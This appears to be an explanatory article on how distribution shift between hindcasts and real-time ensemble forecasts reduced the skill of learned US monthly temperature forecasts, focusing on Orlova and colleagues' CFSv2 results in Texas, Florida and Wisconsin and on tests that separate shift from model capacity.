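# Why learned forecasters lose skill between hindcast training data and real-time forecasts

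## Hindcasts, real-time forecasts and how a shift between them lowers skill

A hindcast, or reforecast, is a forecast of a past date, made afterwards by running a forecast model from the conditions of that time. A real-time forecast is issued by a forecasting centre before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasters train many statistical and machine-learning models on hindcasts, because decades of them exist alongside records of the weather that followed, and then apply those models to real-time forecasts. The models' skill, meaning their accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, depends on how closely the real-time forecasts resemble the hindcasts. Where they differ, a model that scored well in development can perform poorly in use, as happened with monthly temperature forecasts for Texas and Florida after 2010. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's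 training data and the data it receives in use, and "drift" is a shift that develops over time.

### How centres make ensembles and hindcasts

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, ocean and land. The forecast model steps that state forward in time. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast has no useful skill. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) lists these errors among the main sources of forecast error, together with flaws in the model itself. Centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The set of runs is an ensemble, each run is a member, and the average of all members is the ensemble mean. Averaging cancels part of the random error but does not reduce an error that all members share. For example, if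 every member is 2 °C too warm, the mean is also 2 °C too warm.

To vary the starts, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adds small disturbances to the analysis. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) instead staggers the starting dates in its Climate Forecast System version 2 (CFSv2), a coupled model of atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land that has been in operation since March 2011. According to Saha, Moorthi and colleagues, in *The NCEP Climate Forecast System Version 2*, the model's nine-month hindcasts start four times on every fifth day, which gives 24 members for every month except November. The full set has 8,468 runs for 1982 to 2010.

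Hindcasts serve partly to calibrate forecasts. A forecast model tends to drift towards its own climate, which may be warmer or wetter than the real one, and hindcasts show how large the average error is at each lead time. Subtracting that average is called bias correction. Saha and colleagues found that correcting systematic errors added two to three days of skill in predicting the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical storms.

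Hindcasts are also used to measure a system's skill. ECMWF's *Creation of ER-M-Climate*, a page of its user guide, warns that real-time samples from one system are far too small to establish its true performance. A seasonal system produces one set of January forecasts a year, and its developers may replace it before it has produced ten.

The most relevant use of hindcasts here is post-processing, a statistical or learned step that corrects a forecast model's output. Vannitsem and colleagues describe the ideal training set as many past years of forecasts from an ensemble system of uniform design, and hindcasts from the latest model version come closest to it. Centres limit how many hindcasts they run because the same computers could run the model at higher resolution.

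### What a learned model does with them

Orlova, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Ensemble Averages*, built a post-processing system for sub-seasonal forecasts, which look two weeks to about two months ahead. It predicts monthly average temperature or rainfall, two weeks in advance, at 3,274 grid points across the continental United States. The model takes up to 65 inputs per point and month, including each of the 24 CFSv2 members separately, earlier observations and an encoding of the location. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output closely fits the observed values.

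Such a model can learn how individual ensemble members behave. When Orlova and colleagues shuffled the order of the members at every time step, the squared error of their random forest's temperature forecasts rose from 3.17 to 3.65 °C². Members with later starting dates are usually more accurate, and shuffling hides which ones those are. The model loses the gain from learning these patterns if the members' behavior changes.

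They compared several classes of model:

- Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results with a constant. Each grid point had its own equation.
- A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case through a series of thresholds on the inputs and returns the average outcome of the training cases that landed in the same place.
- A convolutional network passes small learned filters across a map, so that a forecast for one city can draw on conditions nearby. Theirs was a U-Net, which turns a stack of input maps into a forecast map.

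The classes differ in model capacity, the range of relationships each can represent. When inputs shift, a linear equation's output shifts in proportion to its weights, while a tree's output stays within the range of its training outcomes.

Developers split the record by date into a training period, from which the model learns, a validation period, on which they choose and tune models, and a later test period, which they use only for the final score. Orlova and colleagues trained on January 1985 to September 2005 (249 months), validated on October 2005 to December 2010 (63 months) and tested on 2011 to 2020. Their inputs were hindcasts for training and validation, and switched to real-time forecasts when the test period began.

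### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. A training set is a sample from their joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

P(X) is the frequency of each input. P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given the input, which a forecasting model tries to estimate. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks students' learning, gives the standard names for three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each outcome, while P(X | Y) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same.

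A learned model can lose skill when its inputs change. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the centre's own analysis, which changed character in May 2026 when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system with new ocean and sea-ice components. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the new analysis harmed the existing versions of AIFS. Adding five months of prototype data to the last stage of training helped, but errors in Arctic near-surface temperature were still up to 30% larger than before when ECMWF scored the forecasts against the analysis. The upgrade had changed this scoring reference as well as the inputs, and the losses were less evident against observations.

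A warming climate changes how often each temperature occurs. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far near-surface temperatures in later decades departed from those of 1959–1968. They used ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather with one fixed system. Larger departures were associated with larger errors in an AI weather model whose parameters they had frozen.

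Zhou (2025), in *Concept drift of simple forecast models*, fitted the same linear equations to the 1950s and to the 2000s, then tested both versions on 2020–2024. The equations estimate sea-level pressure at a point from pressure and its gradients in the surrounding cells. Over Western Europe, the 1950s equations had errors 0.25% larger than the 2000s equations, and 3.11% larger for variations slower than six days. The clearest evidence that the relation between the gradients and pressure changed comes from days in the positive phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, when the pressure contrast between the Azores and Iceland is strong. The gradients on those days barely changed between the two decades, but the weight on the north–south gradient weakened by 21.5% and the weight on the east–west gradient by 51.5%. The loss of accuracy is small, and some of it may come from the 1950s data, because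 the reanalysis is less reliable before the satellite era.

Real cases are seldom this pure. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reserves the term label shift for problems in which the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. In weather forecasting the inputs produce the outcome, because today's state leads to tomorrow's, so the frequency of outcomes can change only if the inputs or the relation between them and the outcomes changes too. In a warmer climate, for example, both the outcomes and the inputs to a weather model are warmer.

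A forecast model that starts to run 2.5 °C too warm changes both the inputs to the post-processing step and the relation between those inputs and the weather, even if the weather itself has not changed. The post-processing step receives higher temperatures than it did in training, and a forecast of 20 °C now goes with cooler weather than it used to.

### Where hindcasts and real-time forecasts part ways

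Hindcasts and real-time forecasts often start from different data. CFSv2 hindcasts start from a reanalysis, while the real-time runs start from an operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that NCEP makes each day with the system then in use. Saha and colleagues used the same cut-off times for incoming observations in both, which reduces the difference.

Until June 2019, ECMWF's hindcasts took their soil and snow conditions from a stand-alone land simulation, while its real-time forecasts used the operational land analysis. The hindcasts ran too warm over the Great Plains of North America, so real-time summer forecasts looked falsely cold once ECMWF subtracted the hindcast average. Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues, in *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re‑forecasts proves beneficial*, report that starting the hindcasts from ERA5 instead, with the real-time forecasts unchanged,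 helped to remove the false signal.

Hindcasts have fewer ensemble members than real-time forecasts because of the computing they require. Hagedorn (2008), in *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts*, wanted as many hindcast members as real-time ones but judged that the full set would take too much computing. The gap has since become wide. ECMWF's *Detailed model description* lists 101 members for its real-time sub-seasonal forecasts and 11 for its hindcasts. If members scatter independently, the variance of the random noise in the ensemble mean is the variance of the scatter divided by the number of members, or about 9% of the scatter's variance with 11 members and 1% with 101. A regression fitted to the noisier 11-member mean will give too little weight to the 101-member mean.

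Forecast model versions also change. ECMWF lists thirteen between January 2015 and May 2026. It reruns the past 20 years with the current version, so its newest hindcasts use the same version as its real-time forecasts. A post-processing model trained on last year's hindcasts may not match that version unless it is retrained. NCEP instead made one fixed set of hindcasts for CFSv2, and Orlova and colleagues state that an identical version of the forecast model produced their training, validation and test data.

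Bias correction creates a subtler difference. A correction estimated from 1982–2010 removes the average error of those years by construction. In real time the centre can only apply the old estimate, so any later change in the error stays in the forecast. Orlova and colleagues raise this as a possible cause of lost skill and describe their hindcasts as already adjusted to fit past observations. Saha and colleagues describe calibration averages that users download separately, so a developer needs to know whether a given dataset has already been corrected.

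The climate also differs between the hindcast period and the forecast. A fixed hindcast archive that ends in 2010 becomes less representative of the current climate every year. ECMWF's 20-year hindcast window moves forward, but its centre is still about a decade before the forecast.

### What a new bias does to R²

Orlova and colleagues score their forecasts with R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observations. A perfect forecast scores 1. Zero matches a forecast of the period's own mean, and a negative score is worse than that. The mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, and their average is the bias. This gives:

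R² = 1 − (error variance + bias²) / variance of the observations

If the observed monthly temperatures at a site, measured as departures from normal, have a variance of 4 °C², and the forecasts have an error variance of 2.4 °C² and no bias, R² is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.40. If the forecasts then start to run 2.5 °C too warm and nothing else changes, the squared bias adds 6.25 °C² to the error variance, giving a mean squared error of 8.65 °C². R² falls to 1 − 8.65/4 = −1.16, even though the forecasts still track the ups and downs as well as before.

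At a place with more variable weather, where the observations have a variance of 9 °C² and the errors a variance of 5.4 °C², R² again starts at 0.40. The same bias lowers it to 1 − 11.65/9 = −0.29.

The loss of R² is the squared bias divided by the variance of the observations, which is 1.56 in the steadier climate and 0.69 in the more variable one. The same bias in degrees therefore lowers R² more where the weather varies less. A bias of 1.26 °C removes all the skill in the steadier climate, and a bias of 1.90 °C does so in the more variable one. A map of falling R² can exaggerate the contrast between regions, so it should be read next to a map of the bias in degrees.

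A shift between periods can lower the skill of even a climatological forecast, which is just the long-term average for a place and time of year. Measured as a departure from normal, this forecast is always zero, so its error variance equals the variance of the observations and its R² reduces to −bias²/variance. Orlova and colleagues used averages from 1971–2000 as a baseline for temperature in 2011–2020. The median score across grid points was −0.17, which corresponds to a bias of about 0.4 standard deviations. The mean was lower, at −0.66, because a minority of locations scored very poorly. They suggest a changing climate as a possible reason for the bias. Their averages and observations also came from different data sets, which may have added further offsets.

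### Why validation on hindcast years misses a later bias

Suppose a forecast model has no bias up to December 2010 and a bias of b degrees from 2011 onwards. The R² for a validation period that ends in 2010 is one minus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of the observations. This score does not depend on b, so it would be the same whether b was 0, 2.5 or −4.

Validating on more years of hindcasts would not reveal a bias that appears only in real-time forecasts. Cross-validation, in which developers hold out one block of the hindcast training data after another, would not reveal it either. Orlova and colleagues used ten blocks to tune their U-Net, all from the hindcast years. These procedures catch overfitting, where a model has memorised its training cases, because overfitting is already present when developers run them.

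The same gap affects the choice of model. Two models with equal validation scores may differ greatly in their sensitivity to b, and the scores cannot be used to identify the less sensitive one. Validation may even favour the more sensitive model, since a model that relies heavily on the ensemble members gains the most while those members are unbiased.

Only data from after the change contain information about b, and at first such data are scarce. The five months of prototype data available for AIFS covered less than half of the annual cycle, and Chantry and colleagues expect further improvement once training includes more.

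## US monthly temperature forecasts that validated well and failed in Texas and Florida

Orlova and colleagues found that linear regression forecast US monthly temperature better than a random forest when validated on hindcast years up to 2010, but worse in real-time forecasts over the following decade. Averaged over the country, R² fell from 0.36 to 0.05 for linear regression and from 0.30 to 0.16 for the random forest. The losses were far larger in Texas and Florida, and Wisconsin had hardly any.

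### How they trained and tested the models

Each monthly forecast is due two weeks before the month starts, so February's is due on 15 January. Besides the 24 CFSv2 members, the temperature models received nine earlier observations: the temperature two, three, four, 12 and 24 months before the target month, and the rainfall, humidity, sea-level pressure and height of the 500-millibar pressure surface two months before it. The random forest and the U-Net also received the encoded location. Orlova and colleagues tried adding sea surface temperatures but left them out because they lowered every model's validation score, from 0.36 to 0.34 for linear regression.

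All three models trained on the same 249 months. Linear regression estimated 33 weights and a constant at each grid point from 249 cases. The random forest pooled all 3,274 grid points, which gave it about 815,000 cases, but neighbouring points have similar weather and so add little independent information. The U-Net trained on 249 national maps, which is few for a neural network.

Orlova and colleagues used the 63 validation months to choose the inputs and to decide which models to combine. The real-time CFSv2 forecasts in their data begin in April 2011, so the test covers the 117 months from then to December 2020. They scored the models on those months only after finishing everything else in the manuscript. The test scores therefore estimate what a user would have obtained by deploying the models in 2011 and leaving them unchanged.

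R² here is the average of values computed separately at each grid point. Forecasts and observations were both expressed as differences from the 1971–2000 average for the calendar month before scoring, so predicting that July will be warmer than January does not raise the score.

### The national scores

| Model | Mean R², validation | Mean R², test | Median R², validation | Median R², test | Mean squared error, validation (°C²) | Mean squared error, test (°C²) |
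|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| U-Net | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 2.26 | 3.65 |
| Random forest | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 3.17 |

Linear regression and the U-Net lost nearly all their average skill, and the random forest lost about half. The random forest was the worst of the three in validation and the best in the test on all three measures. The medians also fell, so the losses were not confined to a few very bad locations.

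The two models differed only modestly in accuracy. The root-mean-square error in validation was 1.46 °C for linear regression and 1.53 °C for the random forest, and in the test it was 1.89 °C and 1.78 °C. A developer who chose linear regression for its validation score would have had the less accurate model in real use. Both models' errors rose between validation and test by more than the models differed from each other in either comparison.

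Changing the inputs made little difference to how much skill linear regression lost. A version that used only the 24 ensemble members scored 0.35 in validation and 0.04 in the test. Another version replaced the members with their mean, kept the other inputs, and scored 0.06 in the test.

In the test, all three learned models still did better than the simple forecasts they were meant to improve on. The ensemble mean had an average R² of −0.47 and a mean squared error of 5.51 °C², and climatology did worse, with an error of 6.57 °C². The ensemble mean's median R² was 0.08, so its low average came from very large errors at a minority of points. At the worst tenth of grid points, its mean squared error was above 9.16 °C², or a typical error of more than 3 °C. The corresponding threshold for the random forest was 4.63 °C², or about 2.2 °C.

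Stacking, in which one model combines the forecasts of several others, had the best national test scores. Orlova and colleagues first trained linear regression, the random forest and the U-Net on half of the training data. They then used the other half to train a small neural network to combine the three models' forecasts into one, and retrained the three models on all the training data. In the test, the stacked model had a mean R² of 0.18, a median R² of 0.27 and a mean squared error of 3.11 °C².

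Its lead over the random forest was small, at 0.06 °C² in mean squared error. Each model's mean squared error has a standard error of 0.02 °C², but Orlova and colleagues warn that these standard errors treat the grid points as independent when nearby points have similar errors, so the lead may be less reliable than they suggest. The paper gives no validation score for the stacked model, so the size of its loss is unknown.

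The U-Net's scores are the least certain. When Orlova and colleagues retrained the models 50 times on random samples of 200 training months, the U-Net's test error varied the most of the three models. It did not consistently beat linear regression on temperature in these trials, which agrees with the main result.

### Forecasts of categories and of unusually warm months

The random forest's advantage was much smaller when the models only had to place each month in the right category. Orlova and colleagues divided temperatures into cold, middle and warm thirds, based on the range in 1971–2000, and assigned each forecast to one of them. In the test period, the random forest was right 58.1% of the time, linear regression 57.3%, the U-Net 53.8% and the ensemble mean 44.8%, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

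These percentages probably overstate the models' skill. In a climate warmer than in 1971–2000, more than a third of months fall in the warm category, so always forecasting "warm" could also beat random guessing. Even so, at some points in Texas and the Southwest, every method did worse than random guessing.

In another test, the models forecast a temperature that the coming month had a 10% chance of exceeding. The score, called quantile loss, adds 0.9 for each degree by which the observation exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each degree by which it falls short, so lower is better. A linear model and a random forest scored almost the same, at 0.318 and 0.320, and stacking again did best with 0.287. This suggests that the random forest's lead in the main test may not carry over to other kinds of forecast, but the comparison is imperfect because Orlova and colleagues trained a separate forest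 for each grid point here to reduce the computing.

### Texas, Florida and Wisconsin

Test R² was negative across large areas of the map. Every model tended to score below zero in the West and in parts of Texas, Florida and Georgia. Orlova and colleagues compared three regions, one each in Texas, Florida and Wisconsin. The ensemble mean and linear regression did badly in the Texas and Florida regions, where the random forest did much better. All three did well in the Wisconsin region. The table gives the mean R² in each period.

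| Region | Forecast | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ensemble mean | 0.19 | 0.36 | −1.55 |
| Texas | Linear regression | 0.53 | 0.49 | −1.29 |
| Texas | Random forest | 0.97 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| Florida | Ensemble mean | 0.11 | 0.34 | −0.87 |
| Florida | Linear regression | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.56 |
| Florida | Random forest | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Wisconsin | Ensemble mean | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
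| Wisconsin | Linear regression | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wisconsin | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The validation scores did not show where the forecasts would fail. The ensemble mean had similar validation scores in Texas (0.36), Florida (0.34) and Wisconsin (0.36), but its test scores were −1.55, −0.87 and 0.39, respectively. Linear regression had almost the same validation score in Florida (0.58) as in Wisconsin (0.57), but its test scores were −0.56 in Florida and 0.51 in Wisconsin. The ensemble mean's training scores were lower in Texas and Florida than in Wisconsin, which might have raised some doubt, but that gap had closed by the validation period.

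An R² of −1.55 means that the ensemble mean's squared error in Texas was 2.55 times the variance of the observed temperatures. For linear regression the ratio was 2.29, so training on past errors had made it only slightly more accurate than the ensemble mean. The random forest's ratio was 1.33, so by this measure it also failed in Texas, though by much less. In Florida it kept a little skill.

In Wisconsin, linear regression remained slightly better than the random forest in the test, by 0.51 to 0.47. The random forest led nationally, but among these three regions it did better only where the other forecasts had failed.

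Comparing training and validation scores, a common check for overfitting, would have flagged the wrong model. The random forest scored between 0.97 and 1.00 in training but only 0.32 to 0.47 in validation. Linear regression's score fell by only 0.04 in Texas and rose in Florida. Yet the random forest lost far less skill than linear regression after validation. Orlova and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library, which let each tree grow until it fits its training cases almost exactly. Near-perfect training scores are normal for such a forest and are a poor guide to its performance on new data.

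Orlova and colleagues chose the regions after seeing the test scores, so the contrast between them is larger than it would be for regions picked at random. This does not affect the national averages. The regional scores are given only as R², so some of the difference between Florida and Wisconsin may come from Florida's steadier temperatures.

Orlova and colleagues suspect a shift between the hindcasts and the real-time forecasts, partly because the ensemble mean improved in Texas and Florida when they subtracted the test period's own average error, a diagnostic step called oracle bias correction.

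### The same experiment with a NASA ensemble

To check that their results did not depend on CFSv2 alone, Orlova and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ensemble from NASA's Global Modeling and Assimilation Office (GMAO). It has 11 members instead of 24. They again used hindcasts up to 2010 for training and validation, and tested on real-time forecasts from January 2011 to January 2018, a period of 85 months. These are the mean R² scores for temperature in the two test periods:

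| Forecast | CFSv2, test | NASA-GMAO, test |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| Ensemble mean | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Linear regression | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| U-Net | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Stacked model | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The forecasts rank in the same order with both ensembles, with stacking first and the random forest second. The random forest's lead over linear regression is 0.03 with the NASA ensemble, compared with 0.11 with the other ensemble. The NASA ensemble mean also has a negative average R² but a positive median (0.12), so large errors at a minority of points again pulled down the average.

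Only part of the CFSv2 pattern can be checked in this way because Orlova and colleagues give no validation scores for the NASA models. It is therefore unknown how much skill those models lost, or whether linear regression led the random forest before the test. Linear regression scored better in the NASA test than in the CFSv2 test, despite having fewer than half as many ensemble members. This may be because NASA's real-time forecasts differed less from its hindcasts, or because of other differences between the ensembles. The shorter test period is probably a minor factor, since climatology had nearly the same mean squared error in both tests (6.57 °C² for CFSv2 and 6.49 °C² for NASA).

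### Rainfall

Rainfall is harder to forecast than temperature, and the models had almost no skill even in validation. With CFSv2 and all the inputs, including sea surface temperatures, the mean R² in validation was 0.00 for the U-Net, −0.06 for the random forest and −0.10 for linear regression. In the test, they scored −0.10, −0.11 and −0.33, respectively, while climatology scored −0.06 and the ensemble mean −0.08.

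Linear regression's apparently large fall, to −0.33, may be an artefact of the inputs. In a separate comparison, Orlova and colleagues report −0.33 for a linear regression that received the encoded location and −0.11 for one that did not. Elsewhere they state that they left this encoding out of their linear models. If the validation score of −0.10 also comes from a model without it, the like-for-like change is from −0.10 to −0.11, almost no loss. In that case, the random forest, which also scored −0.11 in the test, had no advantage over linear regression for rainfall.

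Stacking again gave the best result, with a mean R² of 0.02 and a mean squared error of 2.07 mm², compared with 2.33 mm² for climatology. A simpler stack that combined only climatology, the ensemble mean and a linear regression on the ensemble members had an R² of 0.00 and an error of 2.15 mm². It therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full stack's reduction in error over climatology without the random forest or the U-Net.

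With the NASA ensemble, no method clearly beat climatology for rainfall. Climatology had the highest mean R² in the test, at −0.07, followed by the stacked model at −0.08. The random forest scored −0.18, the U-Net −0.19 and linear regression −0.40. The stacked model had a slightly lower mean squared error than climatology, 2.09 mm² against 2.14 mm², but the difference is about the size of the standard errors.

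## Tests that separate distribution shift from model capacity

The random forest may have overtaken linear regression after 2010 because it can represent more complicated relationships, or because the data changed in a way that hurt linear regression more. A more flexible model would fix a lack of capacity, but a shift calls for newer training data or corrected inputs. Orlova and colleagues looked for evidence in the ranking of the models in validation, the ensemble mean's average error in the test period, and a region where the forecasts kept their skill.

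### The ranking in validation

Greater capacity alone probably doesn't explain the random forest's lead, because a lead due to capacity should also have appeared in validation. There, linear regression was ahead by 0.06 in national mean R², and by 0.17 in the Texas region, 0.22 in Florida and 0.10 in Wisconsin. In Texas, the ensemble mean, which requires no training, also scored higher than the random forest.

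The U-Net's results also suggest that greater capacity alone does not prevent the loss of skill. The U-Net can represent far more complicated relationships than a linear equation, but its mean R² fell by 0.30, almost exactly as much as linear regression's.

Orlova and colleagues use this argument only to rule out capacity as the sole cause, which it does. Capacity could still matter in combination with a shift. For instance, a flexible model might do better in a kind of weather that was rare before 2011 and common afterwards. The two models also differ in how they handle location, not just in capacity.

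Chance is harder to exclude because the validation period has only 63 months, and the published standard errors measure the spread across grid points, not the variation due to which months fell in the period. Resampling whole months, keeping each month's grid points together, would show how often the ranking in validation reverses by chance.

### Oracle bias correction

The ensemble mean has no fitted weights, so it can neither overfit nor lack the capacity to learn. Its sharp loss of skill in Texas and Florida must come from the forecasts, the weather or the relation between them. Orlova and colleagues subtracted the test period's own average error, which shows how much of the loss was a steady bias. R² rose from −1.55 to −0.20 in Texas and from −0.87 to −0.28 in Florida.

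Subtracting each R² from one gives the mean squared error as a multiple of the variance of the observations, which makes the contributions easy to add up:

| Region | Validation | Test | Test after correction | Rise, validation to test | Part of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.64 | 2.55 | 1.20 | 1.91 | 1.35 (71%) |
| Florida | 0.66 | 1.87 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.59 (49%) |

A constant bias therefore accounts for about 70% of the rise in Texas and about half in Florida. The amount removed is the squared bias divided by the variance of the observed temperatures, so the bias was about 1.16 standard deviations in Texas and 0.77 in Florida.

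(The paper's printed formula for R² takes the reference mean from the forecasts instead of the observations. This must be a slip, because climatology would then score exactly zero, and its reported score is −0.66.)

These shares depend on the variance of the observations, which differs between the two periods. If temperatures varied less after 2010, the ratio would rise even with the same error in degrees. If the variance were 25% higher in the test period than in validation, the bias would explain 66% of the rise in Texas and 44% in Florida. With a variance 25% lower, it would explain 80% and 60%. Orlova and colleagues note more extreme temperatures in both states during the test period, which makes a higher variance more likely.

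The shares could be lower for two more reasons. The correction removes all of the test-period bias, including any that existed before 2011. The paper also does not specify whether it subtracts one average or a separate one for each calendar month. Twelve monthly averages fitted to 117 months would remove about a tenth of the random error by chance, which in Texas would be about 0.14 of the 1.35 removed.

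Even after the correction, the ensemble mean was worse than a constant forecast of the test period's own average. For a forecast without bias at a single site, R² depends on two quantities:

R² = 2rs − s²

Let r be the correlation between forecasts and observations, and s the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations. If s was 1 in validation, an R² of 0.36 implies that r was 0.68. The corrected test score of −0.20 could mean either that r fell to 0.40 while s stayed at 1, or that s rose to about 1.5 while r stayed at 0.68. The published scores are not enough to tell which happened. Rescaling the forecasts would separate the two explanations, because it would raise R² to 0.46 if s had risen but only to 0.16 if r had fallen.

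### Wisconsin as a control

In the Wisconsin region, the ensemble mean's R² rose from 0.36 in validation to 0.39 in the test. A processing error that affected the whole test set, or a nationwide loss of predictability, would have lowered it there too.

Wisconsin is a fair control only if a bias as large as the one in Texas would have noticeably lowered its score. A given bias lowers R² less where temperatures vary more, and Orlova and colleagues give no regional variances. Suppose, as an illustration, that the standard deviation of monthly temperature is twice as large in Wisconsin as in Texas, which makes the variance four times as large. The Texas bias would then lower R² in Wisconsin by 1.35/4, or 0.34. The ensemble mean scored 0.39 there, so it would have needed an R² of 0.73 without the bias, twice its validation score. The bias in Wisconsin was therefore probably smaller than the one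 in Texas.

The comparison with Florida is weaker. Florida's bias was smaller relative to the variance, and its temperatures are steadier, so the bias in degrees may have been modest. If Wisconsin's standard deviation were three times Florida's, the same bias in Wisconsin would lower R² by only 0.59/9, or about 0.07, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary differences between periods. A map of the bias in degrees would settle the question, as would control regions chosen for similar temperature variance before anyone had seen the test scores.

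We also cannot tell from Wisconsin what caused the shift elsewhere, because Wisconsin and Texas went through the same two changes. Their forecasts switched from hindcasts to real-time runs on the same date, and both climates had a decade to change. Whichever change reduced skill must have affected some parts of the country more than others.

### Climate change or a change of ensemble

Both the climate and the type of ensemble changed between validation and test, so the study has data for two of the four possible combinations.

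| | Hindcast ensemble | Real-time ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier climate (1985–2010)** | Training and validation | No data |
| **Later climate (2011–2020)** | No data | Test |

The drop in skill from validation to test combines the effects of moving down and moving right in this table, and no analysis of the two filled cells can separate them.

Hindcasts for 2011–2020 would fill the lower-left cell. NCEP would run the unchanged CFSv2 for those years from the same kind of reanalysis as before, with the same starting dates and 24 members. Developers would then apply the models trained on 1985–2005 to these hindcasts without refitting them. The difference in skill between validation and the new hindcasts would measure the combined effect of the later climate and chance differences between the years. The difference in skill between the new hindcasts and the real-time forecasts would measure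 the effect of the ensemble. This second comparison would be especially precise because both sets of forecasts cover the same weather.

In Texas, linear regression scored 0.49 in validation and −1.29 in the test. If it scored about 0.45 on hindcasts for 2011–2020, the change of ensemble would be responsible for nearly all of the loss. A score of about −1.2 would mean the later climate was responsible. The upper-right cell would stay empty because CFSv2 issued no real-time forecasts before 2011, so this test couldn't show whether the change of ensemble would have caused the same loss in the earlier climate.

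The hindcasts would need to start from a true continuation of the old reanalysis. Saha and colleagues mention that NCEP updates both the reanalysis and the hindcast data in real-time operations, but these updates may use the same starting data as the real-time forecasts. The operational analysis differs in some ways from the reanalysis. For example, its atmospheric model uses virtual temperature as a basic variable, whereas much of the reanalysis used enthalpy.

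The existing scores offer some indirect evidence. The midpoints of the training, validation and test periods are May 1995, May 2008 and February 2016, so the climate had 13 years to change between training and validation but less than eight between validation and test. The ensemble mean's R² rose over the longer interval in all three regions, then fell sharply over the shorter one in Texas and Florida. Gradual warming alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and a sudden change in the ensemble fits it better. The evidence is weak because it comes from three hand-picked regions and a short validation period, and a few extreme years can change a regional score abruptly.

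The experiment with NASA's ensemble also helps a little. Its ensemble mean failed less badly than CFSv2's, even though climatology did about equally badly in both tests, so the size of the problem depends partly on the ensemble. But NASA's forecasts also switched from hindcasts to real-time runs around 2011, so this comparison fills the same two diagonal cells for a second ensemble and leaves the other two empty.

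### Were the hindcasts already corrected?

CFSv2's documentation does not support the statement by Orlova and colleagues that the hindcasts "have been debiased to fit past observations". Saha and colleagues map the hindcasts' systematic errors for 1982–2009 and find that near-surface temperature is about 0.3 °C too low on global average, with a stronger cold bias over the eastern United States than in the previous version of the system. Hindcasts already corrected for bias would have almost no average error over those years. NCEP's separate calibration files also suggest the hindcasts come uncorrected.

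The claim also fits poorly with another passage in the study, which notes that the ensemble members may be biased and defines a correction based on the model's own average over the training period. This correction would be largely redundant if the hindcasts already matched the observed averages.

The copy of the hindcasts used in the study may have been corrected, because it came from a multi-model project's archive and not directly from NCEP. Anyone with the data could check by averaging the ensemble mean's error over 1982–2010 for each grid point and calendar month. Averages near zero everywhere would indicate corrected hindcasts, while a pattern like the one on NCEP's maps would indicate raw ones.

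The remedy depends on whether the hindcasts and real-time forecasts were handled the same way. If the hindcasts were corrected and the real-time forecasts were not, part of the shift is a mismatch in data handling, and subtracting the old average error from the real-time forecasts would remove that part. If both were raw, the constant term in the linear regression would have corrected for the old bias, so the failure would mean that the bias had changed. The temperature bias over land seems to have been fairly stable within the hindcast years, even across the 1999 break that altered CFSv2's errors in the tropical Pacific.

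### Refitting on the later years

Training the same class of model on part of the later period tests capacity more directly. New weights should restore linear regression's skill if it failed because the old weights no longer applied, but they will not help much if it failed because a linear equation is too simple for the weather of 2011–2020.

The later months have to serve for both training and testing, so a developer would use blocked cross-validation:

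1. Divide the 117 test months into five consecutive blocks of about 23 months.
2. Set one block aside, along with a few months on either side of it, because neighbouring months have related weather.
3. Fit linear regression on the remaining months and score it on the block set aside.
4. Repeat for each block and combine the errors.
5. Do the same with the random forest.

Random single months would make poor test cases, since the model would have trained on the months just before and after them. The observed inputs cause a similar problem. They include the temperature 24 months earlier, so a temperature in the held-out block can reappear as an input for a training month two years later. Leaving out the observed inputs lowers skill only slightly, as linear regression using only the ensemble members scored 0.35 in validation.

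The small sample is a greater difficulty. Linear regression has 33 weights and a constant at each grid point. Under the standard formula for independent months and normally distributed inputs, estimating them from 249 months makes the expected squared error about 16% larger than that of the best possible linear equation. With the 94 months that remain after removing one block, the excess is about 58%. A refitted model could therefore perform poorly because it had too little data, and the developer would wrongly blame its capacity.

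The developer can avoid this by running the same procedure on 117 consecutive months of hindcasts and using that score as the benchmark. Alternatively, the developer can reduce the equation to a constant and one weight on the ensemble mean, for which the excess error with 94 months is only about 2%. The smaller equation would also show whether the corrected Texas forecasts had lost their correlation with the weather or had only begun to vary too much.

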